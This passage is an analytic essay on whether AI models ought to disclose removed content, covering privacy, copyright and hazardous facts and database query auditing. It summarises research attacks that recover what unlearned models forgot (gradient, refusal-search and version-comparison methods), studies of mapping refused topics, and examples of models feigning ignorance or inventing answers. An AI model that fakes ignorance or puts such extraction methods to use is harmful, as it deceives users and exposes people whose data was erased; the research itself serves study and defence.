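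The value of such evidence depends on the court. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised nine song lyrics and that storing them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law. The judges relied on lyrics that simple prompts had drawn out of the model, not on a removal notice. But under their reasoning, a developer that announced it had removed a song from its model would be conceding that the model had stored it, which was the point in dispute. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model whose weights store no copies of the training pictures is not an infringing copy. An admission of training alone would therefore have helped the claimant less in that case.

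Large sums can also depend on how a developer obtained its copy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The parties used the files Anthropic had downloaded to determine which books qualified. An author could have learned from a removal notice that the model had contained the book, but not where the copy came from. The notice would have been most useful earlier, to an author deciding whether to sue.

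The developer has the most to lose from a careless sentence. American courts generally let one side use the other side's statements against it, and a fixed notice written by the company's staff is easier to attribute to the company than a sentence the model generated. The developer could reply that it blocked the title as a precaution, or that the model learned the text second-hand. Either might be true. Copies of a text, like the song lyrics that Jha and colleagues traced, can turn up far from the official version.

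A leaked document is the worst case, because a removal notice can settle doubts about whether it is authentic. In 2003 the voting-machine maker Diebold demanded that websites take down leaked internal emails about flaws in its products. Its copyright claim confirmed that the emails were its own. A model's notice that a memo was removed "at the request of its owner" could likewise confirm the memo's authenticity to a journalist who had been unable to verify it.

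### How a notice can point to a hazardous fact

Some content is dangerous no matter who asks about it. The developer usually decides to remove such content, so a notice doesn't expose anyone who requested the removal. The people at risk are those a malicious user might harm, and the notice reveals that the developer considers a particular fact worth hiding.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this problem an attention hazard, which arises when drawing attention to an idea increases risk, even if the idea is already known. Someone who wants to cause harm has a vast number of possible methods to choose from, most of which would fail, so anything that points to the promising ones shortens the search. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can do this, because people infer that anything worth hiding must be valuable.

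The best-known example involves Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover spontaneous fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei without an outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant in Voronezh, he went to the university library to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he found no response and saw that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. American physicists had agreed to withhold such papers. Flyorov concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

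His letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had been reporting on the British bomb project since the previous autumn. But his inference was correct, and he made it without access to any secret. It depended on his training, because most visitors to that library would have noticed nothing, and on how narrow the gap was. If every physics journal had closed for the war, he could have inferred very little from the missing fission papers.

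The same reasoning applies to a model's refusals. If one of a field's 1,000 lines of research leads to something dangerous, someone who tries them in random order will need about 500 attempts on average to find it.

| What the model refuses | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| The whole field | About 500 |
| 50 lines, including the dangerous one | About 25 |
| Only the dangerous line, with a notice | 1 |

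A notice tied to one fact spares the searcher most of the search, even if the fact itself stays hidden, while a refusal that covers the whole field doesn't narrow the search at all. The notice helps less in a real search, because an expert can rule out most of the 1,000 lines immediately, and knowing where to look is only part of the work. But experts, like Flyorov, are also best able to use a pointer.

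Researchers who remove dangerous knowledge from models face the same difficulty when they publish their forget sets, because readers can use a list of what a model should not know to learn which knowledge matters. Li and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of more than 3,600 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, and filtered out sensitive items before release.

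A developer can't count on keeping its list of refused topics secret. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues tried to find every topic that a model refuses to discuss. They first tested a small open model whose public safety training data gave them a list to check their results against. With 1,000 prompts they recovered 31 of its 36 refused topics. In a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, they found signs of training on memorised answers that follow the Chinese government's line. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues compared how 14 models answer questions about political figures in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in models from every region covered, mostly suited to the provider's domestic audience.

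These studies map topics rather than single facts. If a model refuses a whole field, the map shows only that field, which an attacker could have guessed. But if it refuses one procedure and answers questions about everything around it, an attacker might find the procedure with the same 1,000 prompts.

A broad refusal turns away students, doctors and safety researchers along with the few people it is meant to stop. Whether it is justified depends largely on who already knows which fact matters. If that is in every textbook on the subject, a trained attacker learns nothing new from a narrow notice, and a broad refusal inconveniences everyone else for little gain. The case for refusing the whole field is strongest when only a handful of specialists have recognised the danger.

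## Whether a silent model hides the removal better

A removal notice about Ruth Pellow harms her only to the extent that silence would have kept the removal secret. If a reporter could find out anyway, the notice does little more than save the reporter some work. The harm therefore depends on what a silent model reveals, where "silent" means that the model gives no removal notice, whether it declines in general terms, answers "I don't know" or makes something up.

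A single "I don't know" is slight evidence of a removal. Suppose a model gives this answer to every question about a removed subject, and also to 95% of ordinary questions about small-town school boards, because it never learned the answers. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, so Pellow's starting probability of 0.01% barely changes. If the question is why a president resigned, a model with nothing removed might fail to answer only 1% of the time. The ratio is then 100, which raises the probability to about 1%. Silence hides a removal better for obscure people than for famous ones, but in both cases it raises the probability far less than the notice in the earlier example, which raised it to 91%.

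These figures assume a user who asks once and reads the reply. Researchers have tested what a more determined outsider can learn.

### Picking out the forgotten question

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, made 258 unlearned models and tested whether an outsider could tell what each had forgotten. In the basic test, a model has forgotten the answer to one question, and the outsider must pick that question from a list of five. Another version of the paper, Mou, Deepak and colleagues' *FUMA*, gives these results for up to 101 models:

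| Method | Access needed | Correct on first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Text | 22.5% |
| Measuring how improbable the model finds the text | Token probabilities | 20–23% |
| Measuring the gradient | Weights | 40.5% |
| Comparing gradients in different parts of the model | Weights | 99% |

The gradient shows how strongly further training on a question would change each weight. Unlearning repeatedly trains the model on a single question, and the researchers think this leaves the weights unusually sensitive to that question. Changing the wording of the model's reply doesn't hide this sensitivity.

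Reading the answers barely helped GPT-4 pick the right question. It succeeded for 16 of 71 models, compared with about 14 by chance, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.16. The answers may still have held a faint signal. When all five questions concerned the same person and GPT-4 had three guesses, it succeeded for 51 of the 71 models, compared with about 43 by chance.

This result probably makes silence look safer than it is. The models gave fluent answers about invented authors instead of refusing, so GPT-4 had no facts to check them against, whereas a reporter with the newspaper story could see at once that an answer about Pellow was wrong. Some models had also forgotten almost nothing. The researchers stopped after 600 passes over the question the model was meant to forget. In one printed example, the model still correctly gave the author's birthplace as Brussels at that point, and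 switched to Montreal only at 700 passes.

When the outsider had the model's weights, longer lists of candidates made little difference. The best gradient method still found the forgotten question among 1,000 candidates 98% of the time. In the hardest test, the outsider had to search a whole benchmark of 2,878 questions about 200 real public figures. The method's first guess was right for 90% of the 30 models. Raising the probability from 1 in 2,878 to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of about 26,000, which is as strong as the evidence from many removal notices would be. But the outsider must already know that the model has forgotten exactly one of those questions. The method always ranks some question first, even if the model has forgotten nothing, and the tests provide no false-alarm rate.

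All of these models were versions of Llama-2 7B, which is small and old, and most had only one fact removed. The developers of a larger model might use a different unlearning method and leave different traces. The 99% figure also depends on adapters, small sets of extra weights that hold all the changes while the original weights stay fixed. The method behind that figure compares gradients in the adapters with gradients elsewhere. If a developer merged the adapters into the main weights before releasing the model, an outsider could not make that comparison directly. Using gradients in the original weights alone identified the right question 33% of the time.

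Removing more than one fact made detection easier. With 20 facts about a subject removed instead of one, the right question's lead over the runner-up grew about twentyfold. Pellow would presumably want the whole story removed, so her case is closer to the one with 20 facts.

### When the text alone is enough

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* seems to contradict the finding that text reveals almost nothing. The outsider in this paper also sees only text and has neither the forget set nor the earlier model, but has many questions that the model still answers, taken from the same body of data. The outsider uses a search program to query the model about different names, returning repeatedly to those that draw refusals.

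When a model had unlearned one subject, the program identified that subject in every run, across three models, three unlearning methods and three benchmarks. On the benchmark of invented authors, it picked the right author from 223 names using at most 5,000 questions. The same number of random questions found the right author only 18.5% of the time. The program then reconstructed between 86% and 95% of the questions in the forget set, depending on the benchmark, but about a third to two-fifths of the questions it listed had never been in that set.

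The two papers are compatible because they tested different kinds of silence. Deepak and colleagues' models replaced one fact with a plausible answer, and GPT-4 read one answer per question. Here the unlearning methods produced refusals across a whole set of questions, and the program had thousands of chances to find the pattern. A model that refuses is therefore much easier to detect than one that makes things up, which is a drawback for anyone who prefers refusals because they are more honest.

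A reconstructed question can be as damaging as its answer. The paper's example is a medical assistant that refuses only when someone asks about a particular patient and HIV treatment. The refusal reveals the association even if the model never confirms it. Removing the answer more thoroughly doesn't help. In one set of tests, the models' replies had no measurable overlap with the forgotten answers, yet the program recovered 96% of the forgotten questions.

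Refusals that resemble ordinary ignorance hide the removal somewhat better. One of the three methods, LUNAR, steers the model's internal activations towards the state they are in when the model lacks the information to answer. The program recovered 78% of the forgotten questions from LUNAR models, compared with 94% and 97% for the other two methods. When the program used the benchmark's original wording instead of simplified questions, LUNAR also accounted for most of its failures on one of the three models. According to the paper, an unlearning method with no distinctive effect on the text might resist the search altogether.

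Finding everyone who has ever made an erasure request would take a far larger search than these experiments. Users could ask a chatbot about millions of people, and the provider could limit or detect automated questions. But a reporter who wanted to check 200 local officials would have a list about as long as the experiment's, and Pellow would be on it.

### Knowing that a model was unlearned

The tests so far assume the outsider knows that content was removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could detect the removal. They gave the same prompts to a model before and after unlearning and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of outputs apart. They used two unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Some prompts were questions about that knowledge, and the rest were unrelated general exam questions and ordinary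 chat prompts.

The classifier could identify an unlearned model with over 90% accuracy, even from questions unrelated to the removed content. Larger models were easier to detect. Chen and colleagues found the clearest traces in the activations just before the model's output, which an ordinary chat user can't see, though the text alone was enough to identify some models. Classifiers trained on one model often worked on another. This matters because an outsider who had the target model from both before and after unlearning would hardly need a classifier.

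A user can know that a model has undergone unlearning without knowing what was removed. OpenAI has a public form for removal requests, so a user who ran a classifier on ChatGPT and detected unlearning would learn nothing about Pellow. The same finding could matter a great deal for a small model. If a clinic trained a model on the records of 50 patients and the classifier detected unlearning, each patient would fall under some suspicion of having objected.

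Detection can also establish that a model has forgotten something, which Deepak and colleagues' method needs as a premise. Someone could then look for what the model forgot. Chen and colleagues took a step in that direction by using statistics of a model's outputs to judge whether a given item belonged to the forget set. They present the recovery of forgotten information as a new risk, but their headline figure of over 90% is for detecting unlearning, not for identifying what was forgotten.

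### A model that recognises what it has forgotten

Unlike most unlearning methods, which leave traces by accident, the method Yang and colleagues propose creates one on purpose, because their system has to detect forgotten subjects in order to refuse questions about them.

Before a language model writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit makes that token more probable. Yang and colleagues combine the logits into a single number called the free energy:

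energy = −T × log(sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all tokens)

T is a temperature setting, and the logarithm is the natural one. If at least one logit is high, the energy is low, which the researchers take as a sign that the model has a confident answer. If every logit is low, the energy is high. With T set to 1 and a vocabulary of only four tokens, the method works as follows:

1. **Measure the original model.** Suppose that the logits are 10, 2, 1 and 0 at some point in an answer. The energy is about −10.0.
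2. **Set two margins.** The top half of the logits, 10 and 2, gives an energy of about −10.0, which becomes the upper limit for content to keep. The bottom half, 1 and 0, gives about −1.3, which becomes the lower limit for content to forget.
3. **Train the model.** Training penalises forgotten content with an energy below its limit and retained content with an energy above its limit. The penalty is the square of the gap. If the four logits for a forgotten answer all fall to −1, its energy rises to about −0.4 and the penalty disappears. Ordinary training on the retained content continues at the same time.
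4. **Set a threshold.** The threshold lies halfway between the average margins, which here is about −5.7.
5. **Check each answer.** The system averages the highest energies in the model's answer. If the result is above the threshold, a refusal template replaces the answer.

On the benchmark of invented authors, the system recognised 100% of the forgotten questions, even when an attacker tried to disguise them, so it works very well for blocking content.

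Yang and colleagues' design looks worse for secrecy, although this is an inference and they did not measure it. A user of a hosted model would see refusals concentrated on the removed subjects. Someone with the weights could also calculate the energy for a list of names and look for outliers. Deleting the refusal step from the software wouldn't prevent this, because training has built the energy gap into the weights. Token probabilities alone would not be enough to calculate the energy, because adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

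How much the energy reveals depends on how high it is for names the model never learned. The tests compare forgotten content with retained content, but Pellow needs to blend in with people absent from the training data. If their energies are also high, they could help hide her, but they may not hide her well. The margin for forgotten content comes from leaving out the top half of the logits, which always raises the energy. Training therefore pushes a forgotten answer to a higher energy than the original model gave the same text, and nothing pushes an unknown name in the same way. Measuring the energy for names absent from the training data would show whether Pellow stands out from them.

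### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Retraining from scratch should avoid these traces, because the new model was never trained on the removed content and has nothing to suppress. A person who has only the retrained model learns nothing about the removal from its weights. But many people may also have the old model or its outputs. Anyone who downloaded an open model can keep the file, and users of a hosted model can save its replies or token probabilities.

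Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, which NeurIPS published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, tested what the old and new versions reveal together. They first trained a model on a full dataset, then went back to the starting model and repeated the training without 10% of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each removed passage and tried to recover the rest. For Phi-1.5, a small model, the share of passages recovered word for word was:

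| Benchmark | New version alone | Old version alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, which uses news and books | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| Invented authors | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Hazardous knowledge | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |

The retrained model revealed almost nothing by itself, but using it alongside the old model more than doubled the old model's recovery rate on two of the three benchmarks. The retrained model shows what the old model would probably have written without the removed passage, so the differences between them point to the passage. The gains were smaller on Llama-2 7B, and on MUSE the rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%. Wu and colleagues also found that the comparison helped less when the old model had memorised the data more thoroughly, presumably because there was less left to recover.

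This experiment measures recovery of the content by an attacker who already has half of it. Other work shows that comparing versions can also expose the removal. In the test with five questions, Deepak and colleagues picked the forgotten one 49% of the time by measuring how much less probable the text had become since the old version. With the new version alone, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that the differences between two versions reveal more about the removed data than the original model does, especially if the attacker sees full probabilities.

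People who made no request can also lose some privacy. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) considers a user who has their own data removed, then compares the model before and after the removal to learn whose data is still in the training set. The paper treats this as realistic because people often have access to both versions when they check that a removal has worked. In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities*, after an image classifier unlearned some pictures, it revealed more about many of the pictures it had kept.

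Comparing versions is harder with commercial chatbots. In the experiments, the removed data was the only planned difference between the versions. A provider's new model usually has new training data and many other changes, so it might lose a fact about Pellow for reasons unrelated to her. A provider could hide removals better by making them only as part of larger updates, but it can't do anything about saved conversations. If a user has a chat from March in which the model explained Pellow's resignation, and in June the new version answers "I don't know", the user has the story and a good reason to suspect that somebody had it removed.

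### What a notice adds at each level of access

How much damage a notice does depends on what the outsider could have learned without it.

| What the outsider has | What a silent model gives away | What a notice adds |
|---|---|---|
| A few replies about an obscure person | Very little | Almost the whole leak |
| Thousands of replies from a model trained to refuse | The removed subject, in tests with a few hundred names or fewer | Mostly a saving of time |
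| The weights after approximate unlearning | The forgotten question, in 90% or more of the best tests on one small model | Little |
| The old and new versions | Often a pointer to the removed content, and sometimes the content | Little |
| Only a fully retrained model | Nothing about the removal | The whole leak |

Most people who ask about Pellow belong in the first row, because they use a hosted chatbot, ask a question or two and can't examine the model's weights. A notice that names her can make them almost sure of a removal they would never have suspected. The notice harms secrecy most when the provider has removed the content thoroughly by retraining the model, because then it may be the only evidence left.

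Silence offers much less protection against a skilled investigator when the model is open. It still offers some protection against everyone else, because most people who download a model will never calculate a gradient. A notice in the model's documentation would give them the same information without any effort on their part. The detection studies measure what is possible in a laboratory, but for Pellow it also matters how many people would try.

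Output filters are an exception to this pattern. On a hosted model, the filter's replies are almost the only evidence that anyone blocked anything, as with the six names in ChatGPT. Someone with the weights of the same model would find no trace of a removal, but could ask it why Pellow resigned and get the answer.

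## What users gain from disclosure, weighed against the leakage

People who ask a hosted chatbot only a question or two are the least likely to notice an undisclosed removal. They are also easy to mislead, because most of them will never check the answer. Suppose a charity is considering Ruth Pellow as its treasurer, and a trustee asks a chatbot whether anything in her past should worry them. If the model answers "I don't know of anything", the trustee may conclude that her record is clean. A removal notice would prevent that mistake, but it would also make the trustee suspicious of her.

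### Four gains, and the replies that provide them

Users can gain four things from disclosure, and they don't all require the same reply.

Disclosure avoids deceiving the user about why the answer is missing. This has some value even if the deception would cause no other harm, because a user who catches one false "I don't know" has reason to doubt the true ones too.

Disclosure also keeps the user from mistaking a gap for proof that nothing exists. Jonathan Zittrain, the Harvard law professor whose name ChatGPT could not write, asked it who had founded the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute he helped found. He recalls in the essay the center reprinted that ChatGPT named two of his colleagues and left him out. It broke off only when he pressed it. Anyone who stopped after the first reply would have seen a list that looked complete.

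A user who knows that something is missing can look elsewhere. The trustee could find the newspaper story about Pellow in a minute.

Finally, disclosure lets users contest a removal that goes too far. The error that stopped ChatGPT on David Mayer's name was crude, but people could see it, and OpenAI soon lifted the block. If ChatGPT had replied that it knew of nobody by that name, users would have had little reason to complain.

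| Reply | Avoids deceiving the user | Shows that a gap isn't proof of absence | Prompts a search elsewhere | Lets the user contest the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the provider accepts complaints |
| Generic refusal | Yes, though it gives no reason | Yes | Yes | Only by guessing at the reason |
| "I don't know" | Only if the model really lacks the fact | Not reliably | Sometimes | No |
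| Made-up answer | No | No | No | No |

A generic refusal already provides most of the first three gains. The trustee who reads "I can't help with that" won't conclude that Pellow has a clean record, and can look her up elsewhere. The removal notice mainly adds the ability to contest the removal, but the trustee only wants to know about a treasurer and may have no wish to contest it.

### Zittrain's argument

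Zittrain argues for more disclosure of such blocks, even though people wrongly guessed that he had asked for his. He treats the filter on his name as a small, visible part of a much larger system of control, in which companies tune their models on sample answers and give them hidden instructions. Companies rarely publish the individual interventions. Zittrain thinks they should, because these "can represent social and moral judgments rather than simple technical ones".

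In his main example, people who ask a chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 can't tell whether the company has altered the answer, or whether it did so to correct errors or under pressure from the Chinese government. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude all gave him straightforward accounts of the massacre, though he notes that answers could vary by person or region. If most chatbots end up running on two or three models, one undisclosed change could reach nearly everyone. With many models in use, a bad answer would be harder to correct, but people would also be less inclined to accept it without question.

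Zittrain doubts that fine print about possible errors helps much. A television commentator shared a list of relatives whom American presidents had pardoned, including a brother-in-law of Woodrow Wilson whom ChatGPT had invented. If people ignore the standard warning about mistakes, they may well ignore a standard warning about removals too.

He asks for a public process for deciding how companies shape their models' answers, and "an independent record of the choices being made". Such a record is different from a notice in every reply. His precedent is Lumen, a Berkman Klein database that logs, in close to real time, changes to Google Search after legal demands over copyright and some other issues. Lumen does not yet log privacy removals, "given the complications there". Pellow's case illustrates the problem, since a public register of everyone who had asked to be forgotten would harm those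 people more than any chatbot would.

For private people, his argument seems to support publishing the rules and perhaps the number of removals, but not the names. It is much stronger for the political interference that worries him most, where nobody's privacy justifies secrecy. He adds that companies can combine disclosure with safeguards against people who would exploit it, but gives little detail about how.

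### A standard of honesty that doesn't require a notice

If unlearning removes a fact, the model can truthfully say that it doesn't know it. *Unlearners Can Lie* bases its definition of honest unlearning on this idea. The model must keep its abilities and stay honest about everything it was meant to retain. It must also have lost the content it was meant to forget, and consistently acknowledge this when asked. The model is dishonest if it confidently reproduces that content, invents something in its place, or declines once and then answers when the user rephrases the question. Any method that trains a model to replace the facts with plausible false ones therefore fails to meet the definition, however well it hides the originals.

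The paper tests nine existing methods on two small open models. The forget set comes from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. One of the better methods, RMU, erases content by pushing the model's internal activations in a random direction whenever the forgotten subject comes up. BLUR and ME+GD also scramble the model's internal features.

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to answer or said it was uncertain. After each refusal, they asked a follow-up question to see whether the model would still refuse. The follow-up was a mild question that an ordinary user might type, not an attempt to break the model.

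| Model | Refused the first question | Refused both questions | Refusals that survived the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| ME+GD | 3.6% | 3.1% | 87% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU with ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR with ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

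With RMU alone, the model was slightly less likely to refuse than before the removal, even though it had lost the facts. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks, it made up a description. A patient who finds an old packet would be far safer if the model said "I don't know".

Training the RMU model to answer "I don't know" raised the refusal rate to 63.4%, but in most of those cases the model stopped refusing at the second question. According to the paper, this happens because such training builds a shallow link between certain trigger words and a stock phrase, so the phrase disappears when the wording changes.

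ReVa, the method that the paper proposes, works on the activations instead of the words. The researchers took 20 prompts that the RMU model already refused and extracted the pattern of activations that went with refusing, called r. They then trained the model to reduce this quantity on the forget set:

loss = average over tokens of |activation − c × r|²

The number c sets the size of the target pattern. Both RMU and ReVa move the model away from the forgotten facts, but RMU uses a random direction, while ReVa uses r, which moves the model towards a state in which it tends to decline. The refusal rate after two questions rose from 26.2% to 45.4%. Applied on top of BLUR, ReVa reached 63.0%, and almost every refusal persisted. The training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for the leading method that trains "I don't know" replies directly.

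Even so, the best of these models did not refuse more than a third of the forgotten questions. The results on multiple-choice questions are worse. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the ReVa models chose it less than 10% of the time. Models unlearned by gradient ascent chose it much more often, but they kept choosing the fifth option when the researchers changed its text to "I like the weather in California". When the options were in random order, the rate for each sentence fell to about 20%, which is what guessing would produce.

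This standard does not require the model to reveal that content was removed. "I don't know" and a plain refusal both count as full successes. A user can therefore get an honest account of what the model can tell them now without learning what it used to contain.

This kind of honesty also leaks less than a removal notice. The RMU model with ReVa refuses such questions about 33 times as often as the original model, so a refusal would raise the chance that content was removed from 0.01% to only about 0.3%.

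### When "I don't know" is true

"I don't know" is honest only if the model lacks the fact, and the refusal rate can't establish that. A better test is to ask for the same fact in another form. *Unlearners Can Lie* does this with four-option questions, on which a model that has forgotten everything should score about 25% by guessing. The method that directly trained the model to reply "I don't know" produced many refusals in conversation, but the model still scored high on these questions, which the paper calls "masked knowledge". Its "I don't know" was therefore false, as it is when an output filter gives that reply for a model that still has the fact.

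Approximate unlearning often leaves a model somewhere in between, like the ones Xiang and colleagues steered. If no question the trustee could type would produce the reason for Pellow's resignation, "I don't know" fairly describes what the model can do for them. If a regulator asked the provider whether the model still held the information, the same sentence would be wrong.

Even when the sentence is true, how much it misleads depends a good deal on the question. If the trustee asks "Why did Ruth Pellow resign?" and the model replies "I don't know," the trustee can still assume that somebody else may know. If the trustee asks "Has any newspaper reported why she resigned?" and the model replies "Not that I know of," the trustee may conclude that none has. Both replies would be equally true, but the second is much more likely to leave the trustee with a false belief.

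It also matters whether the honesty in question is the model's or its provider's. If a library's director withdraws a book and deletes its catalogue entry, an assistant hired afterwards who tells a reader "we have no such book" is being truthful. The director, who knows why the reader will leave with the wrong idea, is more to blame. A fully retrained model resembles the assistant, and its provider resembles the director. The provider could answer much of this objection by telling every user that the model has gaps and that some are deliberate, without mentioning Pellow.

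### What developers' own rules permit

Two large developers have published rules on when their models may withhold the truth. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the October version, set a default against both lies of commission, which are intentionally untrue statements, and lies of omission. A model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds something that would materially change the user's understanding. But where a straightforward answer would reveal dangerous or privileged information, the model should "answer as if it did not know the information in the first place". OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst:

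1. Give a good answer.
2. Refuse to answer.
3. Lie by omission.
4. Lie by commission.
5. Reveal the confidential information.

Under this ranking, an open refusal is better than feigned ignorance, unless the refusal would give the secret away. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user lists three chemicals with mixing instructions and asks whether the model knows of any use for the result, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon. Refusing would confirm the recipe, so the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any use. In another example, the model has confidential instructions never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether the instructions mention it. The model should refuse to answer, because it would also refuse if the word weren't there.

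OpenAI did not mention erased personal details in this passage, so applying it to Pellow requires interpretation. Suppose the removal was a hidden instruction not to discuss her. Under OpenAI's guidance, the model should never have lied to protect instructions it merely assumed were confidential. If a developer had banned the word "delve" without marking the ban as secret, the model should have admitted that it couldn't use the word. By the same reasoning, a model with an unmarked instruction about Pellow should have admitted to having it, which would amount to a removal notice. If the instruction had been marked confidential, the model could have denied knowing anything.

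These rules may not apply to an output filter at all. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which has other layers of enforcement. It also presents the rules as a target rather than a description of current behavior. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o and between 80% and 89% for the later models they tested. Those figures don't show how often the models feign ignorance when they should, because the 596 test prompts covered everyday situations and left out trick questions, and OpenAI expected this exception to arise mostly when somebody was trying to trick the model.

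OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Pretending not to know a blocked fact is hard to reconcile with that definition, though harm minimisation could still justify an exception. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in his newsletter piece *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, but a particular exception could still have been dropped.

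Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, sets a different limit as published in January 2026. Claude may decline to share information, but it should not lie or deliberately create a false impression. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Under those rules, Claude could give a generic refusal about Pellow but could not feign ignorance. On this reading, neither company's rules generally require a notice that content was removed.

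### What a specific notice adds in four cases

Users can already tell from a generic refusal that they haven't had a full answer, so the case for a removal notice depends on what else they would learn from it.

| Subject | What the notice adds to "I can't help with that" | Who benefits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private person | A story about her probably exists, and the provider removed it | People deciding whether to trust her | The person, and others with the same name |
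| Public figure | Somebody changed what the public can learn about him | Voters, reporters, and sometimes the figure | The figure |
| Copyrighted book | The developer probably trained on it | The author | The developer |
| Hazardous fact | This particular fact is dangerous | Very few honest users | Potential victims |

The trustee in Pellow's case is about the best argument for a notice that names a private person. The charity's money is at stake, a generic refusal is easy to ignore, and a right to have data erased doesn't obviously include a right to be trusted as treasurer. But the model can't show the notice only to trustees. Neighbours, employers and former partners would see it too, and most of them have no comparable reason to know. They would also learn that there was something to hide without learning how bad it was. The newspaper story might show that Pellow resigned over a minor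 quarrel, but people who saw only the notice could imagine something much worse.

The trustee can protect the charity in other ways, such as asking Pellow, taking up references or searching the web, but Pellow can't make people forget a notice. The balance therefore favours a generic refusal, or "I don't know" if it is true, but not a false "I don't know", which could give the trustee confidence in a record that nobody had checked.

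For public figures, the balance often favors disclosure. A minister who could have an embarrassing episode removed without announcement could shape what millions of voters read, which is close to what Zittrain fears. Few of those voters would think to search for a story they had never heard of. European law already gives public figures a weaker claim to erasure, so a provider that removes something about one should be able to explain why.

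The strongest objection a public figure could raise is that the removed content may have been false. A bare notice about Brian Hood, for example, could easily suggest that he was guilty of the bribery he blew the whistle on. Giving the reason for the removal mostly solves this problem. Hood had made his complaint public, so a notice that the model kept making false statements about him would have done him little harm and served him better than an error message. Removals involving a politician's medical records or children should be treated like Pellow's case instead.

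A reader who wants a chapter of a novel gains almost nothing from a specific notice. If the model replies that it doesn't reproduce long passages from copyrighted books, the reader knows to buy or borrow the book. A specific notice is more useful to the author, who may learn from it that the developer had a copy. Silence here protects the developer, whose wish for it deserves less weight than Pellow's wish to be left alone.

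The developer can answer that it might stop blocking content as a precaution if every such block could be used as evidence against it. An author could fairly respond that the developer knows what it trained on and could say so. A private reply to the author's request would provide this information without showing every reader an ambiguous sentence.

Specific notices are hardest to justify when the removed content is a hazardous fact. A student may be curious about which fact a developer considers too dangerous to discuss, but knowing it could save an attacker months. The student can still read in a published policy that the model won't help with certain kinds of biology or chemistry, and can object if the policy is too broad.

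However, feigned ignorance isn't a safe substitute. OpenAI's approved reply about the three chemicals was written for a user probing for a weapon. Someone who had found the same containers in a relative's garage might take "I'm not aware of any such applications" to mean that the mixture was harmless. Advocates of feigned ignorance can reply that this person would more probably ask whether the mixture was safe, and that the model should then warn them, but this works only if the model reliably tells the two questions apart. The model could instead refuse to discuss the uses of any such mixture and warn against combining unknown chemicals, which would protect the person in the garage without confirming the attacker's recipe.

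## Results from database theory on refusals that reveal secrets

A chatbot that refuses to discuss any unknown mixture doesn't confirm an attacker's recipe, because it would have refused whatever the recipe was. Researchers who protect databases reached the same idea long before language models existed. They studied how to answer questions about a database, such as a hospital's records, while keeping some facts secret. Biskup and Weibert, in *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation*, trace one line of this research to work by Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet, published in 1983. Later researchers showed that refusing dangerous questions can reveal the secrets, and worked out how to prevent it.

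### Three numbers that add up to 15

Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, credit the standard example to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In it, a database holds three secret numbers. Users may ask for totals and maximums but must not learn any single number. A program called an auditor checks each query and denies it if the answer would reveal one of the numbers.

1. The user asks for the sum, and the auditor answers 15.
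2. The user asks for the largest number, and the auditor denies the query.
3. The user works out that the largest number is at least 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15.
4. If the largest were above 5, say 7, the auditor would have answered. One of the numbers would be 7, but the user couldn't tell which.
5. So the largest is exactly 5, which means that all three numbers are 5.

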